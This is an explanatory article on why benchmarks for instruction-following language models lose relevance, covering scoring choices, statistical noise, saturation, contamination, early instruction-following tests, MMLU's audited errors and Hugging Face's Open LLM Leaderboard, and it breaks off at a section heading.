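# How and why benchmarks for instruction-following language models lose relevance and are replaced

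## What these benchmarks measure and how one can stop being useful

A language model benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems that read and write text. It has a fixed set of tasks, a procedure for running a model on them and a rule for scoring the results. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a change in training helped. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a 2026 podcast episode from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker said most benchmarks stay useful for a few months and very good ones for a year or two.

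Instruction-following models, the kind behind chat assistants, go through several stages of training. Each stage changes what a model can do with a question, and therefore which questions are useful for testing it.

### The stages of training and their tests

The first and longest stage produces a *base model*, which can only continue text, predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models whose data and code are public. Base training for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, covered between five and six trillion tokens and took about 47 days, while everything after it took about nine.

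A base model that receives only the question "What is the capital of France?" may well respond with another quiz question, because text that contains one such question often contains more. Testers worked around this with few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples before the real question so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the standard was five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. On multiple-choice tests, the model often did not have to write anything, because the testing program looked up the probability the model gave to each answer letter and took the letter with the highest probability as its answer.

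*Instruction tuning* continues the training on prompts paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from different text. Afterwards it answers the question about France, and the tester can leave out the examples (zero-shot prompting). Lambert recalls that the tests for one model in the summer of 2024 still mixed prompts with and without examples, and he dates the general switch to direct questions to early 2025. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks, evaluates the chat or instruction-tuned version of a model rather than the base model.

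The next stage is *preference tuning*. A person, or a model standing in for people, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate "reward model" learns to predict these preferences and scores new responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Chat models trained this way wrote long answers to open questions, which have no answer key, so testers turned to human votes and to *AI judges*, language models that grade or compare other models' answers.

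The most recent stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution, and rewards the correct ones. Developers now combine this with training on long written-out reasoning, and models can solve hard mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, Ettinger and colleagues report 4.6% for OLMo 2 32B and 80.6% for its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. RLVR does not explain all of that gain, because the older model had already been trained with a narrower version of it, and the newer one was also trained on worked reasoning in its earlier stages.

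In RLVR, the program that assigns rewards during training is the same kind of program that grades a benchmark, so a developer can train a model on a test's exact format without using any of its questions.

Many current tests give the model a task instead of questions. The model gets a computer, a set of tools and a job, such as fixing a bug in a real software project, and works on it for minutes or hours. A *harness*, the program around the model, sends it prompts, runs its commands and manages what it can see of its earlier work. Lambert argues that the popular benchmarks of any period reflect how models are trained in that period, and the sequence above fits this well. A new training method can therefore make a test outdated even if the test has no flaws.

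### What goes into a score

Changing the tasks, the prompt format, the scoring rule or the choice of which number to report can change a published score and sometimes the ranking of the models.

Auditors rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors. The rate was far higher in some subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the questions had problems. When the auditors scored models on only the sound questions, Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from 16th place to first in virology, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*.

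Prompt format has a smaller effect on average but can still reorder a ranking. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of prompting six models. With the best prompting method, average accuracy rose by 6%, and the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks. In *Brittlebench* (2026), misspellings alone lowered the MMLU score of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, by roughly 2%. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rewording the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the distance between the best and worst of 15 models. Some models still moved as many as seven places because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close. Rewording can therefore easily change the order of models with similar scores, though it rarely makes a weak model look strong.

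Part of this apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring rule. A grader that searches for a phrase like "The answer is B" marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently, and some prompts produce the expected phrase more often than others. When *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) replaced such graders with an AI judge, the correlation between rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.31 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

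Then there is the number itself. Tests of programming often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. The usual way to estimate it is to collect n attempts per problem, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the probability that all k picks are failures. A model that solves every problem half the time scores 50% on pass@1 and about 97% on pass@5, with no difference in skill.

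When a test involves tools, even more of the setup can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. It notes that the top places on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. The harness can make a far larger difference. Lambert cites an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a test built from small interactive games, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a handwritten one. That result is hardly typical, but it is a good reason to ask about the harness before comparing two companies' figures.

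### How big a gap has to be

Two scores can also differ by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could equally well have used. On a different draw the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this wobble. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, it is

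SE = √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions.

Take 541 prompts, the size of a widely used instruction-following test called IFEval, and two models that score 92% and 90%. The gap of 2 points amounts to about eleven prompts. The formula gives standard errors of 1.17 points for the first model and 1.29 for the second. For the difference between them, the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

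√(1.17² + 1.29²) ≈ 1.74 points.

By the usual 95% standard, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3.4 points here. For a 2-point gap to be significant at these scores, the test would need nearly 1,600 prompts.

That calculation does not account for both models answering the same prompts. Models tend to do badly on the same prompts, so comparing their results prompt by prompt cancels some of the luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives a rule of thumb from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of such a *paired* difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. In the example that is roughly 1.2 points, so the gap needed shrinks to about 2.4 points, which is still more than the 2-point lead.

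More answers per prompt would help further. A model's score depends on chance both in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, since most models respond somewhat differently each time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation in answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that paired comparison and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repetition is expensive for long tasks with tools, and most papers in that area report one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run one picked.

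### Five ways to lose relevance

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a long time to saturate, but by 2026 Epoch AI was calling it clearly saturated.

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has seen a solution in training may recite it instead of solving the problem. Tulu 3 checked training sets for text that also appeared in tests and, as Lambert recounts, found overlap between MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and NuminaMath, a popular public collection of training problems.

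Even without a leak, a developer can prepare a model so heavily for a benchmark that it *overfits*, meaning that its gains on the benchmark do not carry over to other tests of the same ability. Ettinger and colleagues reported that OLMo 2 32B scored 85.8% on IFEval but only 36.4% on IFBench, a later test that uses the same kind of instruction with different specific demands. Overfitting would produce such a drop, but the drop alone does not prove it, because IFBench may simply be harder.

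Faulty tasks or answer keys make a test penalise correct work. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions, is about which noble gas was rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Lambert objects that oganesson is probably a solid, probably reactive, and exists only when physicists make a few atoms of it. Errors like this give a benchmark a *noise ceiling*, which is the highest score a model could fairly earn given the broken tasks. Lambert thinks most tests saturate at 90 to 95% for this reason.

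A benchmark can also stop being useful because nobody needs its task measured any more. When people had to prompt models with solved examples, it was useful to know how well a model picked up an answer format from five of them. Hardly anyone now prompts an instruction-following model that way.

### Saturation, stagnation and success

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *saturation* only when the differences between the leading models are within statistical error and those models are close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the leading scores are that close together but well below that maximum, the paper calls it *stagnation*. In both cases the benchmark has lost its *discriminative power*, the ability to tell models apart by more than chance variation. A stagnant benchmark may regain this ability, so it calls for a different response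 than a saturated one.

A benchmark that current models all fail can still be worth keeping, because it can soon become useful as models improve. In the Olmo 3 comparison, OLMo 2 32B and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 4.6% and 4.7% on AIME 2024, too close to show much about which is better at mathematics. The reasoning models in the same comparison scored from about 70% to 86%, a wide enough range for the test to help distinguish between them.

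In practice the boundary is hard to draw. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of a benchmark's true ceiling are rare, so their numerical index of saturation uses the best score so far instead. This places the leading models near the ceiling almost by definition, even on a test that every model fails, so a high index value has to be read alongside the scores themselves.

Saturation can also show that the best models can do the task, provided the benchmark has *construct validity*, meaning that its score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself and see a problem only where scores have converged without the models mastering the task. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the same models' results on new tasks of the same kind.

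## The first tests of instruction following: held-out tasks and small prompt sets, 2021 to 2023

By 2021 researchers could train a language model to translate or to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Instruction tuning began with the question of whether a model trained on many such tasks, each described in plain words, could carry out one it had not been trained on. The first tests of instruction following measured this directly. Small sets of open-ended prompts followed in 2022 and 2023, as people began using models for writing and conversation. Developers no longer use either kind of test to compare leading models.

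### Tasks left out of training

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters, one of which was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To test inference, they trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the other clusters and then gave it inference questions. To test another cluster, they started again from the base model and left that cluster out of training. They also left out closely related tasks, such as paraphrase when they were testing inference.

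The resulting models, called FLAN, beat GPT-3, a larger base model from OpenAI, on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no solved examples. Versions trained on the same data without instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. FLAN gained little on tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence, which a base model can already do, and it beat its own base model on only three of seven such tasks.

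Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, instead used one fixed split between training and test tasks. They tested their model, T0, on eleven datasets covering four types of task it had not been trained on: inference, sentence completion, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, and working out what a pronoun refers to. As in the early MMLU tests, they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They tried several prompt wordings for each dataset and reported the median accuracy. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the eleven datasets, with about a sixteenth as many parameters.

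*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) made the collection far larger and had models write out their answers. Eighty-eight contributors supplied 1,616 tasks, each with a definition and examples of right and wrong answers. The English test used 119 of them, with up to 100 questions from each. Models could train on 757 others, none of which shared a source dataset with a test task.

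### One task and its score

In one of the test tasks, the model has to tidy up a question that the speaker restarted halfway. The published example begins "What kind of, no hold up" and then continues with the finished question, which is also the reference answer: "What describes the proportionality of acceleration to force and mass?" Exact match, the natural rule for tasks with fixed labels, would accept only that wording. For tasks like this one, Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. In its usual form it is

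ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n),

where m is the number of words in the model's answer, n the number in the reference (here 10) and L the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Four possible answers would score as follows, out of 100:

| Answer | m | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference wording | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| "What describes the proportionality of force to acceleration and mass?" | 10 | 8 | 80 |
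| The input, copied without any change | 16 | 10 | 77 |
| "What term describes how acceleration is proportional to force and mass?" | 11 | 7 | 67 |

The last answer is a reasonable clean-up of the garbled input but scores lowest. Copying the input scores higher, and so does swapping force and acceleration, which changes the meaning.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a model could score highly on rewriting and grammar tasks by copying the input, but they defended ROUGE-L as an average over many tasks, with good evidence. They asked crowd workers how often each model's answers were at least as good as the reference answers, and across several models the results had a 0.998 correlation with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L can therefore be used to rank models of quite different ability. But the crowd workers judged answers to the same tasks, so the correlation could not show whether anyone wanted those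 tasks done.

### What customers asked for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models through a web page for trying them out. About 40 paid contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts and ranked models' answers to others. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by instruction tuning it on the written answers and then preference tuning it with the rankings.

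The contractors also judged the models' answers to the test prompts, which came only from customers with no data in the training set. A model's win rate was the share of prompts on which the contractors preferred its answer to one from a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning but no preference tuning. For comparison, OpenAI trained two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0.

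InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the baseline, while the FLAN version won 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%, each with a margin of error of 2 points. In direct comparisons, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. All these models started from the same base model, so a difference in size cannot explain the gap. Preference tuning explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the baseline had no preference tuning and still won most of its comparisons with the FLAN and T0 versions.

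Ouyang and colleagues attributed the result partly to the tasks in public datasets. Researchers had tended to collect tasks that a program could grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no reference answer. Ouyang and colleagues also thought that public datasets lacked the variety of real requests.

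The test favoured InstructGPT because customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of it, and the raters were the people whose preferences it had learned. Ouyang and colleagues checked for both problems in the comparison with plain GPT-3, using prompts written for GPT-3 and a separate group of raters, and InstructGPT still led. They did not report the same checks for the comparisons with the FLAN and T0 versions, and outsiders could not run them because the prompts were private.

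Super-NaturalInstructions produced the opposite result. Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model that Wang, Mishra and colleagues had trained on their own collection, scored 62.0, and an early commercial version of InstructGPT scored 52.1. T0 scored 32.3, barely more than the 28.5 for a program that copied an answer from the examples in the prompt. The team suspected that T0 scored poorly because it had been trained on prompts in a very different style. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, likewise attributed the advantage of models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions to familiar style and formatting. So each test favoured models whose training data resembled it, even when the exact tasks were new to them. OpenAI's test had the better claim to construct validity, because its prompts were at least a sample of what some people wanted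 from a model.

It was also becoming hard to keep test tasks out of the training data. Sanh and colleagues trained a version of their model, T0++, on many more datasets, including those OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. Inference was then the only one of their four original test types still held out. Outsiders could not check what commercial models had been trained on. The Self-Instruct team left OpenAI's newer models out of its Super-NaturalInstructions comparison because the test set had probably been in those models' training data.

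### Small prompt sets

The Self-Instruct team wanted a test closer to everyday use, so some of its members wrote 252 new instructions on subjects such as email, social media and programming. Ordinary crowd workers could not judge many of the answers, such as computer programs or formulas in logic, so the people who had written the instructions graded the answers on four levels from satisfying to irrelevant. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

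Self-Instruct tested a GPT-3 trained on some 52,000 instructions that GPT-3 had generated itself. Counting the top two grades as acceptable, the model came within 5 points of the early InstructGPT, a gap of about 13 answers on 252 prompts. If both models gave acceptable answers around 70% of the time, the rule of thumb for paired comparisons puts the standard error of the difference near 2.9 points, so a gap would have to be about 5.7 points to be significant. The result is compatible with anything from no difference between the models to one twice as large as reported. The graders were also judging their own model, a weakness that more prompts would not have removed.

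The set soon stopped being useful. In March 2023, about three months after the Self-Instruct paper, the Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, wrote that the best chatbots answered the set's prompts so well that people had trouble telling the chatbots apart. The group had built its own chatbot, Vicuna, by training Meta's base model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300.

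To test it, the team had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, write questions in eight categories, and kept ten from each. GPT-4 then read the answers of two chatbots together and gave each a mark out of 10. The totals, out of a possible 800, were:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B, an earlier chatbot built on LLaMA | 583 | 704 |
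| Bard, Google's chatbot | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The announcement's title said Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on Vicuna's score of 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. A footnote to the title called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

Vicuna's total score from GPT-4 on the same 80 questions ranged from 638 to 704, depending on the model it was compared with. That range is wider than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT, so GPT-4's scores were not comparable across pairs. Dividing one total by another also makes large differences look small. LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, had a total that was 74% of Vicuna's, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions.

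### What 80 questions can resolve

Eighty questions are enough to support the finding of a preference over LLaMA. If the actual figure in the sample was 90%, the standard error is 3.4 points and the 95% range is about 83% to 97%, so no plausible new sample of questions would have put LLaMA ahead.

The comparison with ChatGPT is much less certain. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better or equal on 45% of the questions, which is 36 out of 80. The standard error is

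√(0.45 × 0.55 / 80) ≈ 5.6 points,

and the 95% range runs from 34% to 56%. At one end ChatGPT gives the better answer two times out of three, and at the other Vicuna at least matches it more often than not. If two chatbots were close and there were no ties, one would need to win about 49 of the 80 questions before the difference was significant. To detect a 55% to 45% split, the test would need roughly 380 questions. The single categories are weaker still, since five wins out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

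These ranges account only for chance in the choice of questions, not for mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently as a judge. The Vicuna Team had already noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics. Later work found other biases in AI judges, such as rating long answers too highly.

### Impressive answers, unchanged knowledge

Vicuna was one of several cheap chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers, and their apparent success led many people to think that open models had nearly caught up. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built similar chatbots by training base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had shared. In one of two tests, about 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which.

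The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. With 255 prompts, the margin of error is under 6 points, so the small prompt set does not explain this result. Yet training on the broad mix of conversations did not improve the base model's scores on MMLU, HumanEval (programming problems) or Natural Questions (factual knowledge), and sometimes lowered them. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

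The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT did so in 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model answered a question about machine learning with the same layout as ChatGPT, an overview followed by a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors. Replacing the raters with GPT-4, a cheaper grader, produced the same pattern.

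Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match with a short answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicts with tests of this type. They also trained models on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, and the larger model's score rose to 27%. Imitation could therefore raise a score on a narrow target, though part of this gain may also come from format. The crowd workers' ratings were partly right, because the imitation models followed instructions far better than their base models, but the ratings were a poor guide to whether the answers were true.

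### What took their place

Developers replaced the small prompt sets with larger or more careful tests of the same open-ended kind. Lambert names MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena as the standard tests for the chat models of 2022 and 2023. The first two rely on AI judges, and Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public. The Vicuna Team contributed to this change with a more formal study of AI judges, which introduced MT-Bench, and later added a note to its announcement referring readers to that study. Developers also kept using tests with an answer key, such as MMLU, to measure knowledge.

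The idea of grading models on realistic requests has outlasted the early prompt sets. It now takes the form of end-to-end professional tasks, which require much more than a few hours of brainstorming to write. The people who wrote the tasks for GDPval, a recent test of this type, had an average of 14 years' experience in their industries.

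## MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard: when training changes what a score means

Developers kept using tests with answer keys alongside the new chat tests, and MMLU was the best known of these. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in September 2020 with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. Students had gathered the questions from free online sources, as Wolfe recounts. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Most models in 2020 did little better than that, and the best, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

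By mid-2024 several leading models scored about 88% on MMLU. Larger models and more training data explain much of the rise. But from late 2023, developers increasingly trained their models on material that resembled benchmark questions, some far more than others. As a result, two models with similar knowledge could get quite different scores.

### Different ways to mark the same answer

One way to score an MMLU answer is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the four option letters and count the highest as its answer. This method suits base models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the model's most probable next word was "Zygote", which was not an option. The model still earned the point, because it gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

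The other way is to let the model write a reply and then read the answer from it, in which case "Zygote" is wrong. This suits instruction-tuned models, which tend to reply in sentences, provided the testing program can find the answer in the reply. A user on Hugging Face's forum complained that one program expected the first token to be the answer, although most models reply in a conversational tone. Some companies also don't release their models' token probabilities, so testers have to read the text.

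Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, looked into this because of its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking it had launched in 2023. Users had noticed that the leaderboard's MMLU score for LLaMA was far below the one in Meta's paper. The company ran three testing programs on eight base models, with five solved examples in each prompt. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the letters, and HELM, from Stanford University, read the letter that the model wrote. The leaderboard's own program, the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it. Four of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

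| Base model | Letter probabilities | Written letter | Full-answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The scores in the first two columns are close, presumably because the solved examples had already taught the base models to reply with a letter. Under the third method, LLaMA 65B scored almost 15 points lower and fell behind Falcon 40B, while GPT-NeoX 20B rose from chance level to 33.3%. These differences are too large to be luck, since MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions and the standard error of a single score is roughly 0.4 points. Contributors to the Evaluation Harness changed it to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

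Even a single institution could publish two different MMLU scores for one model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that scores on CRFM's new MMLU leaderboard often differed from those on its older, general leaderboard, because only the new one used all 57 subjects.

### Errors in the key and a harder version

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, from three different companies, all scored about 88% on MMLU in mid-2024. MMLU has so many questions that a lead of little more than half a point would be statistically significant at scores around 88%. But a lead that small could easily come from the prompt format, the scoring program or mistakes in the answer key.

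The 2024 audit that estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors measured the last of these. The auditors took 100 questions from each subject and checked doubtful answers against the original source or, if they could not find it, another trusted source such as a government website. In virology, 57% of the questions had problems, and 33% had a wrong official answer.

A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score 93.5%. This is only a rough ceiling, because a model may still pick the official answer to an unclear question, or may have seen an incorrect official answer in training. Still, it suggests that models scoring 88% had little room left to improve.

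Removing the faulty questions also changed rankings within subjects. Besides the rise of Llama-3.1-405B in virology, Wolfe reports that Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B-Instruct fell from first to eighth in college chemistry. Small samples probably account for part of these changes. The new rankings are fairer than the old ones but no more precise. For example, only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, and a score of 80% on 43 questions has a standard error of about 6 points.

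The audit produced MMLU-Redux, a set of the 5,700 checked questions that lets testers correct or drop the faulty ones. This made the test more accurate but no harder. MMLU-Pro, also from 2024, was meant to be both more accurate and harder. It leaves out 5,886 MMLU questions that most of the eight models tested answered correctly, and adds harder questions from science websites and two university-level collections. It has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas.

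MMLU-Pro also has up to ten answer options per question, compared with four in MMLU. If a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores 70% on average with four options but only 64% with ten. In early figures that a user posted on Hugging Face, GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 71.5% on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3 70B scored 82.0% and 55.4%. The gap between the two models was about 7 points on MMLU and 16 on MMLU-Pro.

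Filtering for questions that models get wrong tends to keep faulty questions, because a model will usually "miss" a question whose official answer is wrong. The MMLU-Pro team followed this filter with a human review, then had another model flag remaining problems for a second human review.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard and its two test suites

Hugging Face had started its leaderboard after its researchers tried to reproduce published results and found this nearly impossible. Developers published scores without the code that produced them, and often chose the prompts and settings that worked best for their own models. The leaderboard ran every model with the same set-up, though Clémentine Fourrier, who maintained it, pointed out on Hugging Face in 2025 that this set-up may not be the best one for a given model.

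The leaderboard opened with four tests: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Hugging Face later added GSM8K and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). By June 2024 the leaderboard had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and more than two million people had visited the site in ten months.

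That month the company replaced the whole suite. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gave three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because instruction-tuning datasets included material from both. The tests and the way the leaderboard ran them also had faults. On GSM8K, the program stopped reading a model's answer at the first colon, so some capable models that wrote longer answers scored zero.

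A draft of the same announcement, *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), also describes problems with models that hobbyists made by merging existing ones. A merged model could inherit contamination from a parent without its maker knowing. Makers also picked parents by their benchmark scores, which seemed to raise the merged models' scores on those benchmarks without improving them in actual use. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* still warns that merged models tend to score above their real performance.

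The new suite consisted of:

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge
- MuSR, puzzles of about 1,000 words such as murder mysteries
- the hardest problems from MATH
- IFEval for instruction following
- BBH, 23 reasoning and language tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people

Hugging Face chose tests that human reviewers had checked, that were too new to have leaked widely, or that had restricted access. It left out tests with AI judges because they cost too much to run.

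The company also changed how it averaged the results. With g as the score from guessing, it converted each raw score s to

normalised score = 100 × (s − g) / (100 − g).

A raw score of 30% converts to 6.7 on GPQA, which has four answer options per question, and to 22.2 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Without the conversion, MMLU-Pro looked harder than GPQA, even though most models scored close to chance on GPQA.

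Qwen2-72B-Instruct led on the new scale with an average of 43.0, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.7. On GPQA, the Llama model scored 4.9 (about 29% correct), against 19.7 (about 40% correct) for its base model. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The test format may also have lowered the score, since a model trained to write out its answers can do worse when the test compares the probabilities it assigns to the answer options.

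The second suite lasted less than a year. In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on the company's site that the leaderboard was retired and recommended specialised leaderboards run by others, so that one company no longer had to evaluate everything. A user replied that independent developers had lost the place where they could compare their models with others. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated.

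### Training on the test task

In its announcement, Hugging Face had counted training on "data very similar to benchmark data" as contamination. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats it as a separate practice, *training on the test task*, in which a developer uses knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to choose training data but need not use any of its questions. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in base training, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Meta and Google chose the data for Llama 3 and Gemma partly by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

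To measure the effect, the team collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It divided them at November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often have more training behind them, so the comparison had to allow for *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The team estimated this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted

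A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy, C is its compute and r is the score from guessing. c marks the amount of compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises as compute grows beyond that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

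The team then trained all 56 models on the same extra material and tested them again. For multiple-choice tests the material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for mathematics about 600,000 worked problems. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some went from chance level to a clearly better score. The team repeated the procedure on five tests from the leaderboard's second suite and on multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag:

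| Test | Lead of newer models (points) | Size of the gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, multiple-choice version | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple-choice version | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After the extra training, only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were still statistically significant. The extra training questions mostly had four options, which may have left models poorly prepared for MMLU-Pro's ten. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

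The remaining gap may be real even though it is not statistically significant. In a further analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate its standard error at 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K. The data are therefore compatible with a real lead of about 6 points on GSM8K, though that is still far below 19.

Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the lead on MMLU likewise fell, from 6.3 points to 0.1. The initial lead was smaller, probably because instruction-tuning data usually contains some benchmark material.

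As a check, the team reproduced the effect by giving some of the older models the extra training. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, a lead similar to that of the newer models in the main comparison. When both groups then received the full training, the lead disappeared.

### Why leaked questions are an unlikely explanation

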